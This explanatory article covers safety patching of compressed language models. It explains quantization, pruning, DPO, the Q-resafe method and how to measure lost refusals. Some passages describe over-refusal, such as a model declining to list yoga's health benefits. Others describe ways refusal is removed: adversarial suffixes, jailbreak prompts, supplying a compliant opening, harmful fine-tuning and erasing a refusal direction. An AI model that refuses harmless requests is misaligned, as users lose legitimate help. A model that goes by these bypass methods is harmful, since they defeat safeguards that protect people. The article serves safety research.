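# Brief safety patching of language models after pruning or quantization

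## What is a safety patch for a compressed model?

A safety patch is a small change to the weights of a compressed language model, meant to make the model refuse harmful requests again. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Compression lets a model be stored and run with less memory and computing power, either by keeping those numbers at lower precision (quantization) or by removing some of them (pruning). Chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the original's size and nearly as capable, and that people usually check only its capability. They assume that the copy still refuses the same requests.

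### How a model comes to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to all the tokens it knows. Training on large amounts of text produces a base model, which often complies with harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. The chat version, which its developers had aligned (trained further to be helpful and to decline harmful requests), gave no harmful answers. Developers usually align a model with supervised fine-tuning and a method that learns from preferences between answers.

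Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with answers, making each answer token more likely given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training reduces the loss, which is the sum of −log p over the answer tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so unlikely tokens have the most influence on training. To teach refusal, developers pair harmful requests with refusals.

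Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For safety, these are typically a refusal and a harmful answer. DPO measures how much the likelihood of each answer has changed relative to a frozen reference model, often a copy of the model before this training. It then widens the gap between the two changes in favor of the preferred answer. Pairs with an already wide gap contribute little.

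### What compression changes

The five weights −0.50, −0.13, 0.04, 0.31 and 0.70 span a range of 1.20. Four bits can represent sixteen values, which have fifteen gaps between them, so spacing the values evenly across the range gives a step size of 1.20 / 15 = 0.08. Quantization replaces each weight with the index of the nearest allowed value.

| Original weight | Steps above −0.50 | Stored number | Value after rounding | Error |
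| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| −0.13 | 4.625 | 5 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.04 | 6.75 | 7 | 0.06 | +0.02 |
| 0.31 | 10.125 | 10 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 0.70 | 15 | 15 | 0.70 | 0 |

Each error here is at most half a step, or 0.04. The step would be 0.40 at 2 bits and less than 0.005 at 8 bits. An outlier also widens the step: adding a sixth weight of 3.00 would increase the 4-bit step to 0.23 for all six weights. Quantizers therefore work on small groups of weights, each with its own scale and offset. Kaya's default 4-bit copies use groups of 64, and storing the scale and offset brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

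Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model and takes little compute. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in training, so the weights can adapt to it. AWQ and GPTQ, two widely used post-training methods, choose the rounded values using calibration data, a small sample of text run through the model.

Pruning also comes in two forms. The first sets individual weights to zero without changing the network's shape. Magnitude pruning zeroes the smallest weights. Wanda, a method examined in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the input it receives on calibration text. A weight of 0.1 with an input of strength 10 scores 1.0, so Wanda keeps it over a weight of 0.5 with an input of strength 1, which scores 0.5.

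The second form, depth pruning, deletes whole Transformer blocks, the layers that process the text one after another. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) compares each block's output with its input and deletes the blocks that change their input least. The remaining blocks keep the same weights, but some now receive inputs unlike those they received in training.

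These criteria favor small rounding errors or small changes in how the model handles ordinary text, and none of them measures refusal. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found safety losses even with harmless calibration data, which they attribute to an objective that covers only usefulness.

An experiment by Chhabra and Khalili on pruned models suggests that the choice of calibration data matters. They removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat with Wanda and tested the result with adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker appends to a harmful request to get it answered. The original model answered 9% of these requests. The pruned model answered 24% after calibration on general instructions and 13% after calibration on harmful requests with refusals. Without the suffixes, both pruned versions answered 17% and the original answered 16%. The refusal examples came from the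 same collection as the 100 test prompts, so the results probably overstate their benefit.

Ordinary quality checks can also miss the damage. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six models with their baselines. In nine versions, text quality rose or fell by no more than two percentage points, while refusal rates fell by more than ten points.

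### Align, compress, measure, patch, measure again

After developers align the original model, they or someone else compresses it, and then they measure how much refusal has been lost. If the loss is large enough to matter, they train or compute a patch and repeat the same measurements. The patch can use SFT or DPO again, and Q-resafe uses DPO. It can also draw on the original model, which still refuses and is usually still available.

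That last option is called distillation. The original model, called the teacher, supplies the training signal for the compressed model, called the student. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student learns them by SFT. The student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information. If the teacher gives "I" a probability of 0.7 and "Sorry" 0.25, the student can learn that both openings were acceptable, which a single written answer would not show. Dhoka and colleagues use written answers. The unpruned model responds to harmful and harmless prompts, and its responses become training data for healing, a short fine-tuning run meant to restore several abilities of a pruned model at once.

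A low-rank adapter (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters to train. It keeps the model's weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA. If W is 4096 by 4096, an adapter of rank 16 has a B of 4096 by 16 and an A of 16 by 4096. Together they have 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. Adding BA can still change every entry of W, but each row of the change must be a combination of the 16 rows of A.

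If the developer adds the patch to a quantized model's rounded weights and rounds again to the same set of values, small changes can be lost. In the example above, any change smaller than 0.04 would vanish. The developer then has to keep the adapter separate at higher precision or use a method that takes the rounding into account.

"Brief" can mean few examples, few updates (an update is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples) or few changed weights, and a patch can be brief in one sense and not in another. Dhoka and colleagues' one-million-token healing runs took 239 to 371 updates of 16 sequences each, with rank-16 adapters on every block. Chhabra and Khalili compute a correction for a pruned model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and apply it to the output matrices of a single layer, with no training updates.

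Three rates describe the model before and after patching. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that it answers, so lower is safer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it declines. A model that declines 90 of 100 harmful prompts, answers the other ten and declines 8 of 100 harmless ones has a refusal rate of 90%, an ASR of 10% and an over-refusal rate of 8%. The refusal rate and ASR need not add up to 100%, since a badly damaged model may produce gibberish that neither refuses nor helps. Qi and colleagues use "ASR" only for tests with an attack, whereas Chhabra and Khalili also use it for plain harmful requests.

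The scoring method matters more than one might expect. The method that needs the least compute is searching for stock phrases. Dhoka and colleagues count a response as a refusal if one of 27 phrases appears in its first 300 characters. This catches memorized refusals but doesn't show whether the rest of the answer is harmful, or even coherent. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) therefore add a second model that classifies the content.

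Many studies measure over-refusal with XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. The right baseline is the original model's refusal rate rather than zero, because the three uncompressed models in Kaya's study already fully or partly refused 17% to 26% of these prompts. Dhoka and colleagues average the rate of refusal on unsafe prompts with the rate of compliance on safe ones, so a model that refuses everything scores only 0.5.

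Single prompts are a poor guide to whether a patch has worked. When Kaya rounded three models to 8 bits, their overall refusal rates stayed about the same, but the verdict flipped on 3% to 10% of harmful prompts, sometimes toward refusal and sometimes away from it. (These tests supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, which puts many replies near the border between refusal and compliance.) A repaired model should therefore be evaluated by comparing refusal rates on the same large set of prompts.

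### Why refusal might return quickly

Researchers have proposed two explanations that would make a brief repair plausible, both from work on uncompressed models. The first is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal but lacked the tendency to start one. They also compared base and aligned models token by token on harmful answers and found the largest differences in the first few tokens.

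The same shallowness makes refusal easy to remove. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This damage came from fine-tuning, not compression. The experiment did not test whether a few updates could also restore the opening tokens, though that is a natural guess. A patch that restored only those tokens would presumably share the weakness of the original training, which failed once someone supplied the first words of a compliant answer.

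Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) have since proposed an explanation for the pattern in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives high probability to the tokens that continue it, so there is little left to learn from them, and both SFT and DPO mostly change the first few positions. Their proof assumes the model is nearly certain of the later tokens, but the probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5, so the argument holds only approximately. Other training methods can have more effect on later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged preference training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

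The second explanation concerns the model's activations, the long list of numbers for each token that every block reads and adds to. Arditi and colleagues averaged these activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. In each of 13 open chat models, they found a single direction of this kind that controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga. A rank-one change to each matrix that writes to these activations was enough to disable refusal almost entirely. This suggests that a low-rank patch might restore refusal, at least where compression has only weakened the signal.

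*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) complicates this by reporting cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. Recognizing harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for each, and a model can recognize a request as harmful and still comply with it. A compressed model that still recognizes harm might therefore need only a few examples to reconnect recognition with refusal, while one that has lost the recognition would presumably need more.

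The evidence from compressed models is mixed. Chhabra and Khalili found that a single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model they tested. Quantization left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.99 or more (1 means identical), while pruning reduced the similarity to between 0.34 and 0.90. They think this difference explains why quantized models stay safer than pruned ones. But Kadadekar measured similarities above 0.97 in every quantized model he probed, including ones that had lost much of their tendency to refuse. Kaya also found that quantization could shift activations along the refusal direction without changing behaviour. An intact direction is evidently not enough to keep a model refusing, so measuring it does not replace testing the model's behaviour.

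Restoring refusals may also make a model decline harmless requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted separate activation directions for eleven kinds of refusal in uncompressed models, from safety refusals to replies that a question is incomplete. The directions were clearly different, but pushing activations along any of them made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. A trained patch may be more selective, but a higher refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model has regained its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones or now declines more of everything.

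## How much refusal does quantization remove, and when is repair needed?

Published estimates of how much quantization lowers the refusal rate range from zero to 68 percentage points. Eight-bit models usually refuse about as often as the original. At 4 bits, the drop depends on the model, the quantizer and how the researchers ran the test.

### Where the 42% comes from

Some of the highest figures come from Chen and colleagues, who measured the damage before building their patch. They quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with four methods and tested the results on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. The system prompt told the model to always execute the user's instructions. Before quantization, Llama answered 0.3% of the requests and Gemma 9.2%. The table gives the ASR of the quantized models in the condition with only harmless data.

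| Method | Training besides rounding | Llama, 8-bit | Llama, 4-bit | Gemma, 8-bit | Gemma, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWQ | none | 39.1% | 42.4% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| AQLM | fine-tuning | 17.1% | 18.5% | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| LLM-QAT | fine-tuning of all weights | 15.1% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| QLoRA | fine-tuning of a low-rank adapter | 41.7% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 39.4% |

AWQ's 42.4% can't be compared directly with the 0.3% because the two numbers come from different tests. For AWQ, Chen and colleagues varied the decoding, which is how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, while top-k and top-p restrict the choice to the most likely ones. Under the six settings they report, the 16-bit Llama already answered between 18.2% and 29.8% of the requests, and the 4-bit AWQ version answered between 30.3%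 and 42.4%. The 42.4% occurred at a top-p of 0.7, where the original model answered 25.1%, so AWQ added 17.3 points. (The paper's text attributes the 42.4% to a temperature of 0.95, but its table gives 37.1% for that setting.) Averaged over all six settings, AWQ raised the rate by about 12 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma.

In a separate comparison of bit-widths in the same paper, AWQ on Llama is at 17.4% for 4 bits and 10.5% for 8. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. The natural explanation would be ordinary decoding, and if that is right, the 4-bit loss is about 17 points.

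The other three methods train the model as well as rounding it, here on ordinary conversations from UltraChat, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal. Isolating the effect of rounding would require fine-tuning the 16-bit model on the same conversations and leaving it unquantized, but the paper does not report that result. It does report the equivalent result for fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, which raised the ASR of the 16-bit Llama to 80.3% and that of the three 4-bit versions to between 81.9% and 95.7%, so the examples clearly caused most of the increase in that case.

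The 8-bit columns suggest that fine-tuning also matters a great deal in the harmless condition. QLoRA's ASR on Llama is almost the same at 8 bits (41.7%) as at 4 bits (42.3%). If rounding caused most of the loss, the 8-bit model should be much safer, because 8-bit steps are 17 times finer than 4-bit steps over the same range. Rounding seems to matter more below 4 bits. Between 4 and 2 bits, AQLM's ASR rises from 18.5% to 40.1% and QLoRA's from 42.3% to 82.0%.

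Fine-tuning can't explain AWQ's results, because AWQ doesn't use any. Its 8-bit Llama did nearly as badly as its 4-bit one when the decoding varied, with average rises of 10 and 12 points respectively. The 8-bit result is odd, because 8-bit rounding barely changes a model's predictions, and Kaya found no significant shift in any 8-bit copy after correcting for multiple tests. Part of the rise may come from another difference in setup between the original and quantized models, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

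### Plain requests at 4 bits

Studies that quantize without fine-tuning mostly find small changes on plainly worded English requests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) compared five rounding methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A trained classifier scored the models' answers to Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 instructions that a model should refuse. One of Kaya's tests used 562 harmful requests with no supplied opening, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether each answer complied with the request. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 requests from SORRY-Bench, another collection of unsafe requests, with five example exchanges before each request and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge.

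| Study | Model | 4-bit format | ASR, original | ASR, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Gemma-7B-Instruct | AWQ | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| | | GPTQ | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AWQ | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| | | GPTQ | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AWQ | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| | | GPTQ | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | round to nearest | 1.6% | 4.3% |
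| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | round to nearest | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | round to nearest | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AWQ | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| | | INT4 | 14.7% | 19.0% |

The largest rise in ASR is 4.3 points, and in three rows the quantized model was slightly safer. Chen and colleagues also tested Gemma-7B-Instruct with AWQ, and its ASR rose by about 6 points instead of 2.6.

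Testing only in English can underestimate how much refusal quantization removes. Al Hakim and colleagues also used MultiJail, which has the same harmful requests in several languages. After GPTQ, the share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.3% to 78.7% in English but from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share hardly changed in English but fell by 7 percentage points in Korean and 9 in Arabic.

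### Why one 4-bit copy changes and another doesn't

Harder prompts reveal changes that plain requests miss, and the changes don't all go in the same direction. When Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant answer, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of the 562 requests, compared with 18.0% for the original model. The other two models showed no significant change.

On 400 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests disguised to get past refusal), only Llama-3.2-3B changed. It carried out 34.8% of the requests, down from 45.0%. However, it also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the same style, up from 9.5%. It had evidently become more likely to refuse requests in that style without getting better at recognizing harm.

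Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the weights would have done the same. If W is a weight matrix and E its rounding error, the 4-bit model uses W + E. Kaya built 16-bit models with other errors of exactly the same size. Three had the values of E shuffled within each group of 64 weights, three had random noise from a bell curve, and one had the sign of every error reversed (W − E). Kaya also tested the real error at half and double its size. The table shows how far each version's compliance rate moved from the original's, in percentage points.

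| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled errors and noise, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The effects of random errors cancelled out on average, while the effect of the real error grew with its size and tended to reverse when its sign was flipped. The direction of the change therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding. However, six random versions give only a rough estimate of the effect of noise, and individual versions shifted Llama's result by anywhere from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

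This would account for much of the disagreement between studies. Each quantizer makes its own errors, even at the same bit-width. AWQ reproduced most of the shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B (+1.0). Neither model shifted significantly under Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers. Kaya found no measurement that predicted which copies would change. The half-error Llama, for example, gave harmless text almost the same probabilities as the original did, and would probably have passed a quality check.

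### The largest losses

Kadadekar found much larger shifts than Kaya, testing six models with up to 7 billion parameters in AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF (the llama.cpp file format) at 8 bits down to 2. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, and Phi-2's fell by 55 with GPTQ. With these two methods, Llama-3.2-3B lost 21 to 23 points and Mistral-7B lost 12 to 16. GGUF did much better. As judged by Gemma 3 12B, no GGUF model changed by more than 3 points at 4 bits or more, though changes reached 16 points at 2 bits.

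Kadadekar's paper doesn't separate the effect of rounding from other possible causes of the AWQ and GPTQ loss. Llama-3.2-1B's text quality score rose by more than 8 points after quantization, which rounding alone is unlikely to cause. The three formats ran in different software, so the models may also have differed in chat template (the markers the software puts around the user's message) or in when they stopped generating text.

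The scoring also adds some uncertainty. The losses of up to 68 points appear to come from matching refusal phrases, while the largest changes based on the judge's labels were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. For one 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a second judge, relabeled 11,470 answers from the study's safety tests and agreed with the first judge on 89.9%. None of the ten versions Kadadekar had flagged as dangerous changed category. A 50-point loss is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of using one judge, but no human checked the labels.

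### Gibberish that counts as compliance

Small models seem to lose the most refusal, but a judge's scores for them can mislead. Agnihotri and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on 450 SORRY-Bench requests. The judge scored the original as fulfilling 56.7% of them and the INT4 version 77.6%, while AWQ and 8-bit rounding added only 3 to 4 points. But the researchers also classed 42% of the INT4 answers as incoherent, meaning that more than 30% of an answer's three-word sequences were repeats. Together the two INT4 shares exceed 100%, so at least 88 of the 450 INT4 answers were counted as fulfilling the request despite being incoherent. The whole rise from the original to INT4 was only 94 answers.

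Gemma-7B-Instruct is an even clearer case. After SmoothQuant, a method that rounds activations as well as weights, it produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet the classifiers gave it an ASR of 100%. Al Hakim and colleagues recognized the problem and excluded the model from their later analysis. Refusal training would be the wrong repair for such a model, because its fault is that it no longer gives usable answers.

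With coherent answers, the choice of judge still affects the size of the result. In a second test by Agnihotri and colleagues, a Mistral model fine-tuned to score SORRY-Bench judged 426 answers from Qwen3-4B. This time the original fulfilled 35.9% of the requests instead of 14.7%, and INT4 added 8.2 points instead of 4.3. The prompting probably differed as well as the judge. (The same paper shows that an attacker can exploit the gap between an original model and its 4-bit copy.)

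Kaya compared the AI judge's labels with human labels, all assigned by Kaya. For Qwen2.5-3B with a supplied opening, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of answers and Kaya found it in 38.3%. Much of the gap arose because a 128-token limit cut off many answers just as they began to comply. The estimated effect of 4-bit rounding was 6.2 points using the judge's labels and 19.4 points using Kaya's (95% confidence interval 6 to 33). Both estimates indicate a loss of refusal, but they could lead to different decisions about repair.

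### Could a five-point loss be chance?

Suppose the original model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and the compressed model 90. If each model had answered its own random sample of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 100) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 12. The test can't rule out that nothing has changed.

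Normally, though, both models answer the same prompts. Some prompts are harder to refuse than others, and pairing the answers removes much of that variation from the comparison. Only the disagreements matter. Let b be the number of prompts that only the original refuses and c the number that only the compressed model refuses. Then b − c = 5, and for n prompts the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

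The same totals, 95 and 90, can hide quite different numbers of disagreements.

| Only the original refuses (b) | Only the compressed model refuses (c) | Standard error | Exact p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 points | 0.06 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.0 points | 0.18 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.8 points | 0.30 |

The p-value comes from McNemar's test and is the probability that fair coin tosses would split the disagreements at least this unevenly. Even in the first row, where every change is a lost refusal, the result just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. In the last row, pairing doesn't help at all, but testing more prompts would. With 1,000 prompts and ten times as many disagreements as in the last row, the standard error is 1.2 points and the five-point loss is very unlikely to be due to chance.

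Pairing the answers by prompt reduces the standard error in Kaya's result for Qwen2.5-3B. Of 562 prompts, 68 drew harmful content only from the 4-bit model and 33 only from the original. The paired standard error is 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 if the answers are treated as independent. For the rise of 4.3 points in Qwen3-4B, Agnihotri and colleagues report only the two rates, which give an unpaired standard error of 3.1 points on 300 prompts, so the rise could easily be chance.

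Comparing answers prompt by prompt also reveals changes that cancel out in the total. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), researchers quantized the data that a model stores about earlier tokens but not its weights. With 4-bit storage, DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful prompts fell only from 51.9% to 49.7%, but the model answered 13.3% of the prompts it had previously refused. Such changes don't establish a loss of safety by themselves, as Kaya's 8-bit copies showed, but they mean that similar refusal rates are weak evidence that two models behave alike.

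### What to measure before repairing a model

A developer who suspects a loss of refusals should run the original and compressed models on the same harmful prompts, preferably several hundred, and count how many only the original refuses and how many only the compressed model refuses. If users will write in several languages, the prompts should cover those too. The chat template, system prompt, decoding settings and length limit must be identical, because differences in them could also change the results. The developer should also test an 8-bit copy, as Kaya did. If it shows as large a loss as the 4-bit copy, the test setup is a more likely cause than rounding.

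Both models also need to answer the same harmless prompts, because a model that has become more or less cautious about everything needs different training data from one that confuses harmful requests with harmless ones. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the over-refusal rate on the safe prompts of XSTest was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits across all the models tested, but that it rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

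Evaluators should check the judge against human labels for answers from both the original and quantized models. The most useful answers to read are those where the judge scored the two models differently, because these determine the measured loss of refusal. Evaluators should also read a random sample of the rest to catch errors that affect both models. Incoherent answers should have their own category.

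Developers have to judge how large a loss justifies repair. Kadadekar flags a fall of 10 points, and Kaya treats two models as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 5 points either way. Even a clear loss doesn't always call for a patch. A developer with enough memory can use 8 bits, and one without can try a different 4-bit quantizer and repeat the test, which requires no safety training. A patch makes most sense when the model still writes coherently but has lost refusals on the developer's own prompts, and no safer format fits the device.

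## How does a preference-trained patch repair a quantized model?

Q-resafe, which Chen and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, trains a quantized model to favor the original model's answers over its own. It lowered the attack success rate of a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat from about 42% to 1.8%, close to the original model's 0.3%. Most of that repair seems to come from the preference training. Q-resafe is also designed to change only "safety-critical" weights, but the evidence that this helps is much weaker.

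### Where the preferred and rejected answers come from

Q-resafe starts with a set of prompts, which can be ordinary chat questions. The original model and the quantized model each answer every prompt. Chen and colleagues label the original model's answer as preferred and the quantized model's answer as rejected, without checking which is safer. If the original model is unavailable, they suggest using another well-aligned model.

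Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment*, had already used such pairs to improve general chat quality, with a method they called QDPO. They had noticed that one changed token can make a whole answer go wrong. When they asked Mi:dm-7B, a Korean-English model, about the circle of fifths in music, the 16-bit version described "a musical diagram". It gave "musical" a probability of 46% and "visual" 15%. A 4-bit AWQ copy gave "musical" 17% and "visual" 32%, wrote "visual" and then described a circle divided into 360 degrees. After QDPO, a 4-bit copy gave "musical" 30% and "visual" 23%.

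GPT-4 compared the 4-bit copies with the 16-bit model on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions. A copy made by plain rounding lost 69% of the comparisons in English. QDPO reduced this to 40%, while distillation from the original's token probabilities reduced it only to 53%. On another model, Vicuna, QDPO and AWQ both lost 44%. These comparisons measured chat quality rather than refusal, where a changed word would matter even more if it turned "I cannot" into "Sure".

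Lee and colleagues also offer a proof that the original model's answer is at least as good as the quantized model's. They use the original model as the standard of quality, which can be a mistake for safety. In Kaya's test on 400 jailbreak prompts, only the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 54 of them, and only its 4-bit copy complied with another 13. Preference pairs built from those 67 prompts would mostly reward compliance, so training on them would bring the copy closer to the original by making it less safe.

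A safety classifier can filter the preference pairs used to train a patch. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) keeps a pair only if the classifier Llama Guard 3 rates the preferred answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. Q-resafe has no such filter. The models in the 2025 experiment were 4-bit, but the patch was meant to correct excessive compliance after instruction tuning, not damage from quantization.

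### The loss, with numbers

For each pair, Q-resafe uses the standard DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π_Q(y_w|x) / π_Q₀(y_w|x)] − β log [π_Q(y_l|x) / π_Q₀(y_l|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Q₀ is the quantized model before patching, kept frozen as the reference, and Q is the model being trained. π(y|x) is the probability that a model writes the whole answer y. The expression in the outer brackets is the margin, m, and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m) converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how much a change in probability counts, and Chen and colleagues use 0.01.

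Before the first update, Q and Q₀ are the same model. Both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer has gained 20 nats and the rejected one has lost 30. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so a gain of 20 nats over a 100-token answer makes each token about 22% more likely on average. The margin is then

0.01 × (20 − (−30)) = 0.5,

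and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474.

Chen and colleagues argue that DPO discourages the patched model from moving far from the quantized one, which should protect its other abilities. At a β of 0.01, that restraint is weak. A pair's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(m), where m is the margin, and in the example this factor has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.38. At the more common β of 0.1, the same changes would give a margin of 5 and a factor of 0.007, leaving the pair with almost no further influence. Reducing the loss to 0.1 takes a combined change of about 225 nats at a β of 0.01 and 23 nats at 0.1.

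The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the preferred answer had lost 10 nats and the rejected one 60, the loss would still be 0.474, even though the preferred answer had become less likely. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that refusals are becoming more likely, so developers still have to test the model's behavior. Pairs with identical answers contribute nothing to training, because the two terms cancel. If both models refuse but word it differently, the pair trains the model to prefer one wording over the other, and half of its effect is to make a refusal less likely.

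### Choosing which weights to change

Q-resafe scores every weight w by

|w × ∂ℓ/∂w|,

where ℓ = −log p(y|x) is the loss for predicting an answer y to a calibration prompt x, and ∂ℓ/∂w is its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.03, so Q-resafe would pick the smaller weight. It averages the scores over the calibration prompts and selects the highest-scoring share. Chen and colleagues justify this step with research suggesting that a small fraction of the weights carries a given ability, yet their default share is 60%.

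Q-resafe's score comes from a pruning method called SNIP and is not specific to safety. When computed on ordinary chat data, it identifies the weights that matter for ordinary chat. Critical Weight Protection, by Al Hakim and colleagues, corrects for this by measuring each weight's importance with squared gradients on AdvBench and subtracting a multiple of its importance on ordinary instructions. It keeps the important weights at 16 bits and does no training. Q-resafe's score is also always zero for a weight that quantization has rounded to exactly zero, even if losing that weight caused the damage.

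The patch itself is a low-rank adapter. Chen and colleagues write the update as AB, with A as the tall matrix and B as the wide one. From the selected weights they derive one mask for A and one for B, each made of ones and zeros. Where the mask is 1, the entry takes a normal training step. Where it is 0, the entry keeps its current value:

A ← M_A ⊙ (A − η ∂L/∂A) + (1 − M_A) ⊙ A

Here ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and η is the learning rate, the size of each training step. B follows the same rule.

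The difficult step is converting the selected weights into masks on A and B, which Chen and colleagues call MapMask but don't define. Each entry of A affects a whole row of AB, and each entry of B affects a whole column. For example, a rank-1 patch for a 2 × 2 weight matrix has entries a₁ and a₂ in A and b₁ and b₂ in B, so the four weight changes are a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₂b₂. If only the top-left and bottom-right weights are selected, changing any one of the four entries changes one selected weight and one unselected weight. Higher ranks allow finer control, but control over an arbitrary selection in a large matrix remains incomplete.

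Chen and colleagues also define the patch with a mask on the product AB itself, which would leave every unselected weight unchanged. Their step-by-step algorithm omits that mask, so following it would probably change weights throughout the matrix.

Q-resafe scores the weights again every 1,000 updates, since the patch may have changed which ones matter. A run with ten training examples and five passes through them has at most 50 updates, so Q-resafe scores the weights only once, at the start.

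### Putting the patch back into low precision

After each update, Q-resafe rounds AB to the quantized model's number format and adds it to the quantized weights. If the rounded update uses the same step size as the weights, small changes disappear. If it uses finer steps, small changes survive, but the sum no longer fits the weight's original sixteen values and needs extra storage. Chen and colleagues don't specify which step size they use. Their reported model sizes don't help, because they list 3.5 GB for both patched 4-bit models even though the 16-bit versions differ in size, at 17.1 GB for Gemma and 12.6 GB for Llama.

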